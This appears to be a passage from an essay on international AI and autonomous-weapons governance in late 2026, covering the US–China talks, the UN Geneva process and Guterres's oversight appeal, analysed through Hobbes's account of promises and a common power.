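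Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this pledge. Without a written pledge, the two governments can easily disagree later about what they promised. For example, an officer who approves a target every few minutes might satisfy one government's idea of human involvement but not the other's.

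On 21 November, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

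Two days later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year", November 2026). Of all these steps, his appeal comes closest to asking for the kind of judge Lloyd describes, but he cannot make any government accept one.

These steps resemble Hobbes's laws of nature, which rulers have to follow only when it is safe, much more than the start of a common power. The governments were willing to talk, which took little effort and was fairly safe, but some of the strongest avoided commitments that might restrict them. Nobody gained the authority to decide whether a state had broken its word, or the power to punish it.

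Promises among equals can still have some force. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers a character he calls the Fool, who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and that a known promise-breaker cannot expect to have any. According to E-IR's *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR*, the passage shows that anarchy leaves room for cooperation as well as conflict.

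Hobbes's reply works for the United States and China as long as each expects to need other countries' trust. A state that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage might think it would never need an ally again, and then it would have little reason to keep its word.

A common power could still develop gradually, for example if the new dialogue led to shared chip inspections and then to a body that could order a project to stop. But the talks are slow compared with some forecasts of AI progress. The experts on autonomous weapons have until late 2028 to finish their draft, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.
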